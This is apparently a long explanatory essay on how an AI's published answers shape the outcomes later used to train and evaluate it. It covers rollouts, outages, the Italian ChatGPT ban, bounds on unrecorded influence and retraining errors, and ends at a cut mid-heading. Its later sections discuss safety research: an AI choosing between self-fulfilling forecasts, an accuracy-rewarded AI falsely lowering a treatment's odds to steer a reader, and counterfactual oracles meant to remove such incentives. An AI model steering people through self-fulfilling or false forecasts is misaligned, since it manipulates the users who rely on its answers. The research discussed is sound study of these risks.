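A popular AI has already influenced many of the outcomes that a new experiment would use as its baseline. The analyst can correct for this if influence depends only on current use, the effects add up, and the starting share of records with a consultation is known. In the population of 1,000 records, the rate of good outcomes would be 0.35 when 20% of the records had a consultation and 0.40 when 40% did. The slope is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and extending the line back to zero consultations gives the correct baseline of 0.30. An analyst who treated 0.35 as the no-answer baseline and divided the rise of 0.05 by 0.4 would get a total effect of only 0.125.

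Past answers can also affect outcomes regardless of current use. Suppose a newspaper published the AI's advice years ago, and this permanently raised every outcome by 0.10. The two rates would be 0.45 and 0.50, the slope would still be 0.25, and the line would reach 0.40 at zero use. A staged rollout can estimate what would happen if nobody used the AI now, but this differs from the no-answer baseline if earlier answers still have effects.

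Staged rollouts are most useful before the first release, or for a subject on which an AI has not yet given advice. If a company replaces an old model with a new one in stages, the experiment estimates the effect of the replacement, not the combined influence of both models. A chatbot company would also have trouble keeping the share of people who get AI advice at zero, because people could switch to a competitor.

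### Outages and bans as rollouts in reverse

An outage or a ban works like a staged rollout in reverse because it suddenly reduces the share of people who can consult an AI. As with the ChatGPT trading outages, the drop can reveal influence that users and non-users share.

But to estimate the total effect, an analyst would need to know how far use had fallen. In the population of 1,000 records, cutting the share from 0.4 to zero would lower the average by 0.10, but cutting it to 0.2 would lower the average by only 0.05. Researchers seldom know how many people found another way to get answers.

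A short interruption also leaves some of the accumulated influence in place. In the state where teachers keep using methods that worked, suppose 40% of schools have had the AI long enough for the pass rate to settle at 0.40. If the state withdraws the AI, the rate falls to 0.35 in the first year, 0.325 in the second, and eventually 0.30, so a one-year ban would reveal only half of the AI's influence. The immediate fall would be even smaller if people kept skills they had learned from the AI, as support workers seemed to do during outages of their assistant.

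The best-known example is Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after the data protection authority raised privacy concerns. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the authority gave no warning and was not responding to ChatGPT's economic effects. Changes in Italy that didn't happen in similar countries are therefore reasonable evidence of what the ban did.

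Several studies have used public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days of the country's ChatGPT ban, after which releases recovered. Italians also used tools to get around internet restrictions more, so some of the temporary fall may have occurred because programmers spent time restoring access.

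A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that analysis and reached a different conclusion. It compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the first four after it began. It found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italian users' work, although they resolved fewer of the problems listed on their projects. In the first two business days of the ban, less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce something. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with faulty code or distracting them.

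Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Restoring access increased their reviews, discussions and reports of problems by 9.6%. Less experienced programmers gained the most output from having ChatGPT, which is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

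The difference in timing may explain part of the disagreement. Software projects can take weeks, so four working days may be too short to see the effects of losing an AI. Over several months, though, other differences between countries have more time to affect the results. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from timing.

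Both studies estimate the effects of losing ChatGPT while other AI tools were still available, not the effects of losing AI completely. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such substitution and concluded that it was unlikely to have changed their results much.

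Italy's ban on ChatGPT also affected the stock market. According to WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu and colleagues compared changes in the value of Italian companies across industries and concluded that the ban hurt productivity and changed investors' behaviour. Share prices partly reflect investors' expectations, so a fall during the ban could reflect fears of a longer restriction as well as the loss of ChatGPT that month.

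Interference can also bias the comparisons between countries. In one analysis, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at projects with contributors from both Italy and the comparison countries. If an Italian programmer lost ChatGPT and fell behind, a French colleague might have done the missing work, which would exaggerate the difference between them. If the French colleague had to wait for the Italian's code, both would have produced less, which would understate the difference. Code that either had already written with ChatGPT's help remained in the project throughout the ban.

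## How large could the unrecorded influence be?

A randomised release can prove that answers changed at least a certain number of outcomes. A gradual release can give a single estimate of the total if the developer is right about how influences combine. A developer who isn't sure of that can still calculate the full range of influence consistent with the records. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with no assumptions about the unobserved outcomes, then checking how much each added assumption narrows the range.

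### The worst-case range

We can observe what happens without AI answers only in records that those answers could not have influenced, such as the results of students who graduated before the AI's release. For every other record, we know what happened with the answers in circulation but not what would have happened without them.

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a share u of the records are unreachable, and those records have an average outcome of a. Without any answers, the average for the remaining records could have been anything from 0 to 1. The baseline for the whole dataset therefore lies between

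u × a and u × a + (1 − u).

The width of this range is 1 − u, the share of records that answers could have reached. Manski derives the same range for other kinds of missing outcomes, such as those of people who don't reply to a survey.

In an invented dataset, 30% of the records are unreachable and average 0.30. The other 70% average 0.42, so the overall average is 0.384. The unreachable records contribute 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 to the baseline, and the others contribute between 0 and 0.70, so the baseline is between 0.09 and 0.79. The average influence is 0.384 minus the baseline, which is between −0.406 and 0.294, so we can't tell whether the AI's answers raised or lowered outcomes.

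If no record is unreachable, the baseline could be anything from 0 to 1, which we knew before looking at the data.

Collecting more records doesn't narrow the range and can widen it. If the developer keeps the old records and doubles the dataset with new ones, the unreachable share falls from 30% to 15%, and the width of the range rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

Treating untagged records as unaffected by AI answers can produce a range that excludes the true baseline. In the earlier population of 1,000 records, 600 had no tag and averaged 0.38, so the formula would put the baseline between 0.228 and 0.628. The true baseline of 0.30 is inside that range only because the spillovers were moderate. If the baseline were 0.10 and the spillovers were 0.70 times the share of records with a tag, instead of 0.20 times, tagged and untagged records would have the same averages as before, but the true baseline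 would be outside the range.

### Which records reveal the baseline?

How much an untagged record reveals depends on what the developer assumes about interference. In *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, Manski (2013) describes assumptions ranging from only a person's own treatment affecting their outcome to anyone's treatment possibly affecting anyone else. Intermediate assumptions are that people may interact only within groups, or that outcomes may depend on the share of people treated but not on who they are.

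We can apply this scale to the 1,000 records. With no interference, all 600 untagged records show the baseline, and the range is 0.40 wide. If influence stays within schools, only records from schools with no consultations show the baseline. If those records are a quarter of the total, the range is 0.75 wide. If outcomes depend on the share of all units with a consultation, no record shows the baseline, because that share was 0.4 for everyone.

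Randomising consultations may not help. Manski (2010), in the working-paper version of *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, found that random assignment generally does not narrow the range when some people are "leaders" who may affect outcomes throughout the population. The analyst whose query led to the truancy headline would be a leader. Even if a coin toss decided whether the analyst consulted the AI, the records would contain only one of the two possible results.

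### Assumptions that narrow the range

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" states that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A developer therefore needs to know what each assumption contributes and whether any evidence supports it. To compare some assumptions, we can divide the invented dataset further:

| Records | Share of dataset | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 30% | 0.30 |
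| Untagged, far from any consultation | 20% | 0.37 |
| Untagged, near a consultation | 30% | 0.42 |
| Tagged | 20% | 0.47 |

Each row of the next table makes one assumption about the reachable records:

| Assumption | Baseline | Average influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 to 0.79 | −0.406 to 0.294 |
| Answers never lowered an outcome | 0.09 to 0.384 | 0 to 0.294 |
| Answers changed the average of the far untagged records by at most 0.02 | 0.160 to 0.668 | −0.284 to 0.224 |
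| Answers changed the average of all reachable untagged records by at most 0.05 | 0.265 to 0.515 | −0.131 to 0.119 |
| Without answers, reachable records would have averaged 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.265 to 0.335 | 0.049 to 0.119 |
| Without answers, reachable records would have averaged 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.084 |

Assuming that answers never lowered an outcome rules out negative influence but leaves the upper limit at 0.294. Kline and Tamer (2017), in *Econometric Analysis of Models with Social Interactions*, describe how similar assumptions narrow the possible range when people in a group affect each other. A developer can check the assumption about answers by looking for anything in limited supply, such as tutoring places. Choi gives another case where it could fail, in which police reduce crime in some areas by pushing it into others.

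If the AI changed the average outcome of all the reachable untagged records by at most 0.05, the remaining range is 0.25 wide. This is slightly narrower than the 0.294 that remains if answers never lowered an outcome. The reachable untagged records average 0.40 across the near and far groups, so with this cap they would have averaged between 0.35 and 0.45 without the AI. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tagged records, which could still have had any average without the AI.

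The developer can compare this cap with the unreachable records, which average 0.30. If answers added at most 0.05 to the untagged records, something else must account for at least half of the difference between 0.30 and 0.40, and the developer should be able to identify it. A developer could instead cap the number of changed outcomes. A lower bound from a randomised release might then show that the cap was too low, but could not show that it was high enough.

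Assuming that reachable records would have averaged exactly 0.30 gives a single answer. It treats their missing baseline outcomes as "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with its value. Manski argues that this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful here because the unreachable records are older, and much besides AI may have changed since. A developer could check how much the average varied from year to year before the release. If it typically moved by up to 0.05, a range of 0.25 to 0.35 would be easier to defend than exactly 0.30.

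Comparing groups can also narrow the range. Manski gives an example in which data from three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer could do the same with several school districts that seem likely to share a baseline. If their ranges didn't overlap, the districts could not all have the same baseline.

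Manski argues that a wide worst-case range shows how little can be concluded from the data without assumptions that people may dispute. He is answering objections like William Cochran's. By his account, Cochran helped propose a similar analysis of missing survey answers in 1954 but later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. A range of 0.70 is too wide for correcting training data, but it shows that when a developer reports an influence of 0.084, nearly all of that precision comes from an assumption.

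### Influence that weakens with distance

The cap of 0.02 on far untagged records comes from a weaker assumption, that influence fades as it spreads. Michael Leung proposed a version of this assumption, called approximate neighbourhood interference, in 2022. Xu and Forastiere (2026) explain in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* that, under this version, one person's treatment may affect people well beyond their immediate contacts, but the effect diminishes with distance in the network.

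Suppose all the consultations one step away from a unit can together change its outcome by at most 0.04, and that this limit halves with each further step, to 0.02 at two steps and 0.01 at three. All the consultations three or more steps away can then change the outcome by at most 0.02 in total. Untagged records at least three steps from any consultation are therefore almost as informative as unreachable ones. In the invented dataset they make up 20% of the records, and using them reduces the width of the range from 0.70 to about 0.51.

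Experiments can test whether influence fades in this way. Xu and Forastiere define a separate spillover effect for each distance, comparing people's average outcomes when different shares of the people at that distance receive the treatment. Using a randomised trial of a maternal and child health programme in Honduras, they estimate the effects of treating people's direct contacts and their contacts' contacts. If a similar trial of AI answers found equally large effects at both distances, the developer should drop the assumption.

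Even a favourable result would cover only influence that travels through the network the researchers measured. All of a newspaper's readers are one step away from the analyst's query, wherever they live, and so is everyone who buys a product whose price the query influenced.

### Influence that people pass on

A developer can also limit the total by modelling how people relay influence. Suppose a consultation changes its own unit's outcome by d. That unit passes a fraction r of the effect to each of m others, who each do the same in turn. The first round of relays adds mr × d across all units, the next adds (mr)² × d, and so on. When mr is below 1, the total is

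d × (1 + mr + (mr)² + ...) = d/(1 − mr).

If m and r are the highest plausible values, this is an upper limit. With m = 3 and r = 0.2, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so a consultation that adds 0.05 to its own unit's outcome adds at most 0.125 in total. The formula also fits Ana and Ben, the friends who each passed on half of any gain in their exam scores. With m = 1 and r = 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so the 4 points that Ana's consultation directly added led to a combined gain of 8 points.

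At mr = 1, each round is as large as the one before, so there is no upper limit. Even below that point, a small change in m or r can change the limit greatly. With m = 3, raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the multiplier from 2.5 to 10. In the population of 1,000 records, the total effect was five times the direct effect, which corresponds to mr = 0.8. A developer who assumed 0.6 would have set the upper limit at half the true total effect.

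People differ in how many contacts they have and what fraction they pass on. Bhadra and Schweinberger give a more general version in which each pair of people has its own strength of influence, and the total is again a sum over successive rounds. Kline and Tamer describe a similar condition for a common economic model in which each person's outcome depends partly on the average outcome of their contacts. The model has a definite solution if the weight on that average is between −1 and 1.

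Measuring r is hard when everyone in a group influences everyone else. A student's score might rise because classmates' scores rose, or because the consultations about those classmates affected the student directly. Kline and Tamer explain that data from such groups may not be enough to distinguish these two causes, a difficulty economists call the reflection problem.

Chains of contacts can help us estimate unrecorded influence. Suppose Carl influences Ben and Ben influences Ana, but Carl and Ana don't know each other. If a consultation about Carl raises Ben's score by 2 points and Ana's by 1, half of Ben's gain must have carried over to Ana. Such chains are less common than we might expect, because friends of friends are often friends too.

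The relay model is least useful for published answers. If 1,000 schools read a headline and each passes its effect on to 1,000 others, the model no longer gives a bound once r reaches 0.001, which is probably too small a fraction to measure.

### Could interference overturn a finding about direct effects?

A sensitivity analysis measures how far an assumption can fail before a conclusion changes. Recent methods for interference mostly concern the direct effect, and two of them need no information about who influences whom.

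Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that a standard comparison such as the tag contrast equals an average direct effect plus a bias. The bias depends jointly on how strongly other people's consultations affect outcomes and how much those consultations differ between tagged and untagged units. If one unit's consultation is unrelated to everyone else's, and tagged and untagged units are otherwise alike, the bias is zero no matter how strongly other people's consultations affect outcomes.

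Let Λ be the most that other people's consultations can change a unit's average outcome. Let δ measure how much the pattern of those consultations differs between tagged and untagged units. It is 0 if every pattern is equally likely for both groups and 1 if the groups have no pattern in common. If other people's consultations don't change the direct effect, the bias is at most δ × Λ.

Suppose the tag contrast is 0.05 and Λ is 0.20. The bias could account for the whole contrast once δ reaches 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is called the breakdown point. Calculating it for several values of Λ gives a breakdown frontier:

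| Largest effect of other people's consultations (Λ) | Breakdown point (δ) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |

If Λ is below 0.05, no value of δ can overturn the conclusion that consulting the AI helps the units that do so.

To allow for sampling error, the developer can first subtract 1.645 standard errors from the contrast. With a standard error of 0.01, the breakdown point for Λ = 0.20 falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

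δ can be large even when the problem is small. If a developer fixes the total number of consultations, each tagged unit has one fewer tagged unit around it than each untagged unit does. The patterns of tags around tagged and untagged units therefore never match, so δ is 1, even though a difference of one consultation in 1,000 hardly matters.

Owusu and Avila Márquez therefore offer another version for cases in which only the share of other units with a consultation matters. The developer can estimate part of the difference in this share from the tags. Suppose 45% of a tagged student's classmates have tags on average, compared with 37% of an untagged student's. If going from no tagged classmates to all of them can change an outcome by at most 0.20, the bias from this gap is at most about 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016. To explain the whole contrast of 0.05, the gap would have to be at least 0.25, about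 three times as large as the one in the records. A reader can judge the size of this gap more easily than a value of δ.

But the observed gap can be small even when the bias is large. Owusu and Avila Márquez ran simulations based on a study of whether temporary-agency jobs in Italy led to permanent ones. The direct effect of an agency job on the chance of a permanent contract was about 0.18. When workers took agency jobs independently of each other, the standard estimate had no bias. When all the workers in a postcode took them together, the bias was 0.012, and when a strong shock affected the entire region, it was 0.158. Yet the regional shock left the gap within postcodes close to zero, because it affected every postcode. The launch of a popular AI model could have the same effect, since people in every school might start using it at once.

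These simulations also showed that the usual standard errors were about three times too small when whole postcodes acted together, and about 16 times too small under the strong regional shock.

Ortyashov and Ghassami (2025), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference*, also allow for unmeasured differences between treated and untreated units, such as better teachers being keener to consult the AI. They divide the bias into a part from differences in baseline outcomes and a part from differences in spillovers. For each part, the analyst multiplies the variability of the outcomes or spillovers, the variability of the error in the estimated chance of treatment, and the correlation between that error and the outcomes or spillovers. The analyst does this for treated and untreated units and combines the results.

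Suppose every unit has an estimated 40% chance of a consultation, baseline outcomes range from 0 to 1, and spillovers range from 0 to 0.20. The analyst allows the errors in the estimated chances to have a fifth of their maximum variability and sets the correlations at 0.5, with signs that maximize the bias. Spillovers then contribute about 0.02 to the bias, and baseline differences contribute about 0.10. Spillovers alone could not explain a tag contrast of 0.05, but unmeasured baseline differences could. A developer should therefore consider both before deciding that a contrast is safe from interference.

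### When a developer has the wrong rule for spillovers

A developer may know who influences whom but still be wrong about how the influence works. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues, 2026) calculates ranges for direct effects, spillovers and their combination in this situation. The method covers cases where the developer wrongly treats all contacts as equally influential, sets a threshold in the wrong place, or leaves out influence from beyond a person's direct contacts.

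For example, suppose each of a student's ten classmates has a 50% chance of having a consultation, and the developer assumes that spillovers begin once five of them have one. The chance that at least five do is 62%. If the true threshold is four, the chance of reaching it is 83%, and if it is six, 38%. The method uses the ratios between these probabilities to limit how different the truly exposed students could be from those the developer counted as exposed. If 42% of the students counted as exposed graduate, the range for the truly exposed students is about 32% to 56%.

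Schröder and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks of 1,000 and 6,000 people. The ranges contained the true effects when the researchers allowed for at least as much error in the assumed rule as there was, but sometimes missed them when they allowed for only half as much. In a test with influence from beyond direct contacts, the ranges for the direct effect averaged 9% of the width of the full range of outcomes. But as the allowance for error grows without limit, the ranges expand to cover every possible outcome.

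### Reporting the spillover that would overturn a conclusion

Owusu and Avila Márquez recommend that researchers state exactly which effect they are estimating and publish the range of possible effects along with the breakdown frontier. They also suggest expressing the strength of interference in familiar units, such as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation, and comparing the breakdown point with a difference observed in the data.

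Developers can report conclusions about total influence in a similar way. Suppose a developer of the invented dataset wants to claim that the AI's answers raised outcomes overall, and knows from an experiment that each consultation raises its own unit's outcome by 0.05. Since 20% of the records have tags, direct effects add 0.01 to the overall average. Spillovers would cancel this if they lowered outcomes in the reachable records, which make up 70% of the dataset, by an average of 0.01/0.70, or about 0.014. The developer should publish that figure next to the claim. In a school with a fixed number of tutoring places, a harmful spillover of that size would be quite plausible.

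A claim that the answers raised the overall average by no more than 0.15 would be much safer. Tagged records average 0.47, so even if all their outcomes would have been zero without the AI, they account for only 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.094. The claim would then be false only if answers had raised the average of the reachable untagged records, which are half of the dataset, by more than 0.112. Those records average 0.10 more than the unreachable ones, so the claim holds even if the AI caused that entire difference. It could still be false if something else, such as a recession, would have pulled the average of the reachable untagged records below 0.288 without the AI.

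## How should a predictive model learn from tags that are incomplete?

A developer who can only place the AI's influence within a range still has to train the next model on the records. That model should treat influence as an unobserved variable, which it infers for each event using the tag as evidence. A tag is strong evidence of influence, but a missing tag is only weak evidence against it. Deleting the tagged records and training on the rest would treat every missing tag as proof that the AI had no influence.

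### What a missing tag implies

Suppose AI answers influenced 500 of 1,000 events, 40% of the influenced events have a tag, and tags are never false. Then 200 influenced events have a tag and 300 don't. The 500 events that AI answers didn't influence also have no tag, so AI answers influenced 300 of the 800 untagged events. A missing tag therefore lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to 37.5%.

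If π is the share of events that the AI influenced and s is the share of those that have a tag, the chance that the AI influenced an untagged event is

π(1 − s)/(1 − πs).

The log doesn't reveal π or s separately. It shows only that 20% of events have a tag, which is π × s, and many combinations give that figure:

| Events the AI influenced | Share of those with a tag | Chance that the AI influenced an untagged event |
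|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% |

A developer who treats untagged records as the no-answer baseline is assuming that the top row is correct. Choosing between the rows takes evidence from outside the log. For example, a school district could interview the teachers of 80 randomly chosen untagged students. If a forecast had reached 30 of those teachers, directly or indirectly, and affected what they did, that would support a figure of 37.5%. But teachers can't report influence they don't know about, such as a tutoring place that went to someone else's student, so this figure may be too low.

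Other details in a record can also change the probability that the AI influenced an untagged event. Suppose newspapers had reported the AI's forecasts shortly before half of the untagged events that it influenced, but before only 10% of those that it didn't. A report is then five times as likely before an influenced event, so it raises the odds of influence from 0.6 (300 to 500) to 3, a probability of 75%. Without a report, the probability falls to 25%. A model trained on ordinary text could draw many such inferences, provided that its training doesn't treat a missing tag as "no influence".

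The model also needs to estimate how much the influence changed the outcome. If untagged students graduate at a rate of 0.66, and influence reached a share of 0.375 of them and raised their chance of graduating by 0.10 on average, the baseline is 0.66 − 0.375 × 0.10, or about 0.62. If influence raised their chance by 0.20, the baseline is about 0.59. Estimating this effect from the tagged students would be risky because their teachers read the forecasts themselves, while influence reached untagged students second-hand or through competition for tutoring places and may have harmed them.

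More records may not settle the question. *CAFE* (2026) presents a method for predicting what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. It shows that the answer can stay uncertain even when an analyst knows the exact distribution of the observed data, because several causal structures can fit the same data but imply different outcomes for the individual. The method trains a neural network on synthetic cases to average over those structures according to their probability. A model that handled tags this way would give a spread of possible baselines instead of a single figure. However, where the records can't separate two explanations, the explanations' weights come from the prior, so the developer should check whether another reasonable prior would give a very different spread.

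### How an error survives retraining

A developer who treats untagged records as the baseline can pass an error from one model to the next. In an example from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the AI forecasts. If the company would have earned 6 and the AI forecasts 6, it earns 7.8, because the forecast influences investors and customers.

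Imagine many such companies, all with a baseline of 6, and an AI whose first forecast is also 6. The developer deletes the tagged records and trains the next model to predict the average profit in the others. If forecasts influenced a share w of the untagged records, the next forecast is

(1 − w) × 6 + w × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × current forecast).

Repeating this calculation gives the following forecasts:

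| Untagged records that forecasts influenced | After one retraining | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 37.5% | 6.68 | 6.83 | 6.86 | 6.87 |
| 75% | 7.35 | 7.96 | 8.23 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 7.80 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 10.50 |

With 37.5%, the forecast settles 0.87 above the baseline even though the developer removed every tagged record. At that point the forecast equals the average profit in the untagged records, so testing it on those records would show no error. If more people heard about the forecasts without consulting the AI, w would rise and the error would grow.

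Accuracy is a poor guide here for a more general reason. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that developers can efficiently find forecasts that match average outcomes within many groups at once, however the forecasts affect those outcomes. The method learns from records of people's features, the released forecasts and the outcomes. As in the bypass example, we can't tell from the match how much the forecasts influenced the outcomes. Perdomo adds that such forecasts may be useless for telling people apart. Suppose students always graduate at whatever rate the AI forecasts. A forecast of 50% for everyone would then be perfectly calibrated but explain none of the variation between students.

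### Questions that take influence into account

Instead of correcting each record, a developer can ask the model a question that allows for influence. Two papers from the Scientist AI programme suggest three such questions. To see what each requires, suppose that all the training records come from a period when the AI forecast 6 and the companies earned 7.8, and that none of the records has a tag. A model could fit them perfectly by learning that these companies earn 7.8 whatever the AI forecasts. It would then get all three questions wrong:

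| Question | Correct answer | This model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will a company earn if nobody sees the forecast? | 6 | 7.8 |
| What will it earn if the AI releases a forecast of 8? | 9 | 7.8 |
| Which forecast will still be correct after its release? | 10.5 | 7.8 |

The records contain only one forecast, so they have the same problem as logs from a deterministic model. To correct one student's record, a developer would need to know what would have happened in that student's case. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that even data on interventions are generally not enough to show this for a particular past case.

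The no-influence question comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes asking how likely an event would be if the AI's answer had no effect on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. The paper warns that several different forecasts might each come true if released, which would let an AI choose between futures. The no-influence question is meant to leave only one correct answer.

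Conditioning a forecast on the premise that nobody reads the AI's answer works only if the model gives that premise some chance of being true. A conditional probability is the chance that two things happen together divided by the chance of the condition. If the training data implied that people always read the AI's answers, an unread answer would have a probability of zero. The conditional probability would then be zero divided by zero, and any forecast would be equally valid.

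Even when the question is well defined, the model will output 7.8 instead of 6 unless it has learned the unrecorded effects correctly. The question also removes only the influence of the answer to that question, so earlier answers and those of other AI systems would still have their effects. To get the no-answer baseline, the developer would have to ask about a world with no AI answers at all, which may be much further from anything in the data.

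In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues train the model to answer interventional questions, which are about what will happen if someone sets the released forecast to a certain value. This differs from learning that the AI made that forecast. An AI's forecast of a 35% chance that a student will graduate is evidence that the student's marks are weak, but the same forecast is no evidence about the marks if a developer set it.

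To answer an interventional question, the model has to predict the effect of the cause that the question specifies. Staging toy cases of performative prediction, as the paper suggests, could teach it some effects. For example, volunteers could play a game in which each chooses red or blue after seeing a forecast of how many will choose red. The model could learn from the results how people respond to a forecast they read. That wouldn't necessarily teach it how a school responds to a headline, or how a rival's purchase changes a price.

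The scheme requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so the model can predict the effects of a new forecast only if the same kind of effect has already occurred. As the dataset grows, it must also become as informative about the world's causal structure as all observable facts together. Even those facts could fit several causal structures, in which case the model should remain uncertain.

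The paper's third question applies when the system releases a forecast. Its Definition 3.41 requires

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here q is the forecast, Q is the model's prediction, and "do" means that someone sets the released answer Q̃ to q. The forecast must equal what the model predicts, given the effect of releasing that forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses the term "fixed point" for such a forecast. For the companies, the fixed point is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

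The definition compares the forecast only with the model's own prediction, so a model that had not learned of any influence could release 7.8 and satisfy the definition even though the companies would earn 8.88. This mistake would show up in later records, but a wrong answer to the no-influence question could go unnoticed for years, because people read the forecast and nobody sees what would have happened if they hadn't.

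Before releasing each answer, the 2026 scheme also estimates how much releasing it rather than withholding it would raise the odds of a specified harm, with the treatment of all other questions unchanged. This resembles a direct effect, and many small increases could each pass the check. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.001 and the increases added up, a 1% risk would become 2.7%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the difference between the whole pattern of releases and releasing nothing, which is closer to a total effect. They acknowledge that passing the check on each answer doesn't guarantee staying within this limit. A model that had learned only from tag contrasts might estimate the individual effects well but badly misjudge the total.

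A fourth option is to forecast the outcome separately for each action the reader might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) examines this approach. The AI might put a student's chance of graduating at 80% with tutoring and 55% without it. If the forecast affects the student only through the school's decision about tutoring, neither figure changes when the school reads them. To learn such forecasts, the model needs records of who had tutoring, which may be easier to collect than records of what influenced the decision. The model would still miss a student who loses a place to someone else.

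Hudson's main concern is that this creates a new incentive to give false predictions. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another a quarter of the time. An AI rewarded for accuracy could falsely put the better treatment's chance of working at 20%, so that the reader chooses the other one, whose result is easier to predict. Hudson proves that scoring two or more AI systems against each other can remove this incentive.

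### Does the no-influence question describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the no-influence question even when the model answers it correctly. Once someone reads the answer, its premise is false. When an investor reads a forecast of 6, the forecast is public and the company will earn 7.8. Heitzig argues that people consult an AI because they want its answer to influence them. He thinks developers should accept the influence and remove the AI's freedom to choose between self-consistent answers.

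His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the AI answers 10%, the startup's chance becomes 10%. Answers of 80% and 90% also come true, though 80% does so only precariously. An AI that picks one of these numbers makes a decision about the startup's future that the founder never asked it to make.

Heitzig proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule selects. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the AI reports the set C. The set must satisfy

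C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The AI reports a set of possible chances of success. If readers narrow the set to any part of it and act on that part, the resulting chance of success will still be in the set. Every chance in the set could also come about this way. Several sets may meet these two conditions, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest one, which is the one the AI reports.

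The rule has a simple result if the report must be an interval, people's response never falls or jumps suddenly as the forecast rises, and reporting a range never produces an outcome outside those that its individual values would produce. The interval then runs from the outcome with no information to the self-consistent forecast that someone would reach by repeatedly asking the AI to allow for its last answer. For the companies, it runs from 6 to 10.5. The steps between are 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, as in the bottom row of the retraining table.

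The startup has a 40% chance of success if the AI reports nothing. Because this is below the precarious value of 80%, repeated asking lowers the forecast to 10%, and the smallest set leaves out 80% and 90%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-consistent forecast, which gives a range from 10% to 90%. He leaves open which version is better, so people still have to choose a rule, but they can do so in advance and in public.

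This method depends even more on learning the effects of answers, because the model must predict how people would respond to every set the AI might report. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since only the report the AI makes is followed by an outcome.

The best reply to his objection is that developers can make the no-influence premise true some of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "counterfactual oracle", whose answers the system occasionally hides at random. An automated process waits for the outcome and then scores the hidden answer, while answers that people see receive no score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because the score depends only on what happens when nobody reads the answer.

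Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies that followed their profit rule. A small neural network learned only from the cases with hidden forecasts. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not on public forecasts. The public forecasts correctly predicted what would have happened without them but, as Heitzig's objection implies, not what actually happened.

Readers often need to know what would happen if the answer had no influence. A school wants to find the students who would drop out without help, and a self-consistent forecast might give those students a high chance of graduating because it already counts the help. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that people who ask an AI to identify future dangers want its predictions to help prevent those dangers. The no-influence answer is therefore a good basis for deciding what to do, but someone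 who wants to know what will happen after the answer's release needs a different one.

Hiding answers also provides direct evidence, so the model doesn't have to infer a hidden answer's effect from other records. Like any random release, it does not remove spillovers from other answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that people must not put the same question to a second AI after the system hides the first answer, because the outcome would then reflect the second AI's influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the answers disappear only within the AI's model of the world. People still receive the answers, but no real outcome tests whether the model is right about the effects.

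### Two different reasons for reporting a range

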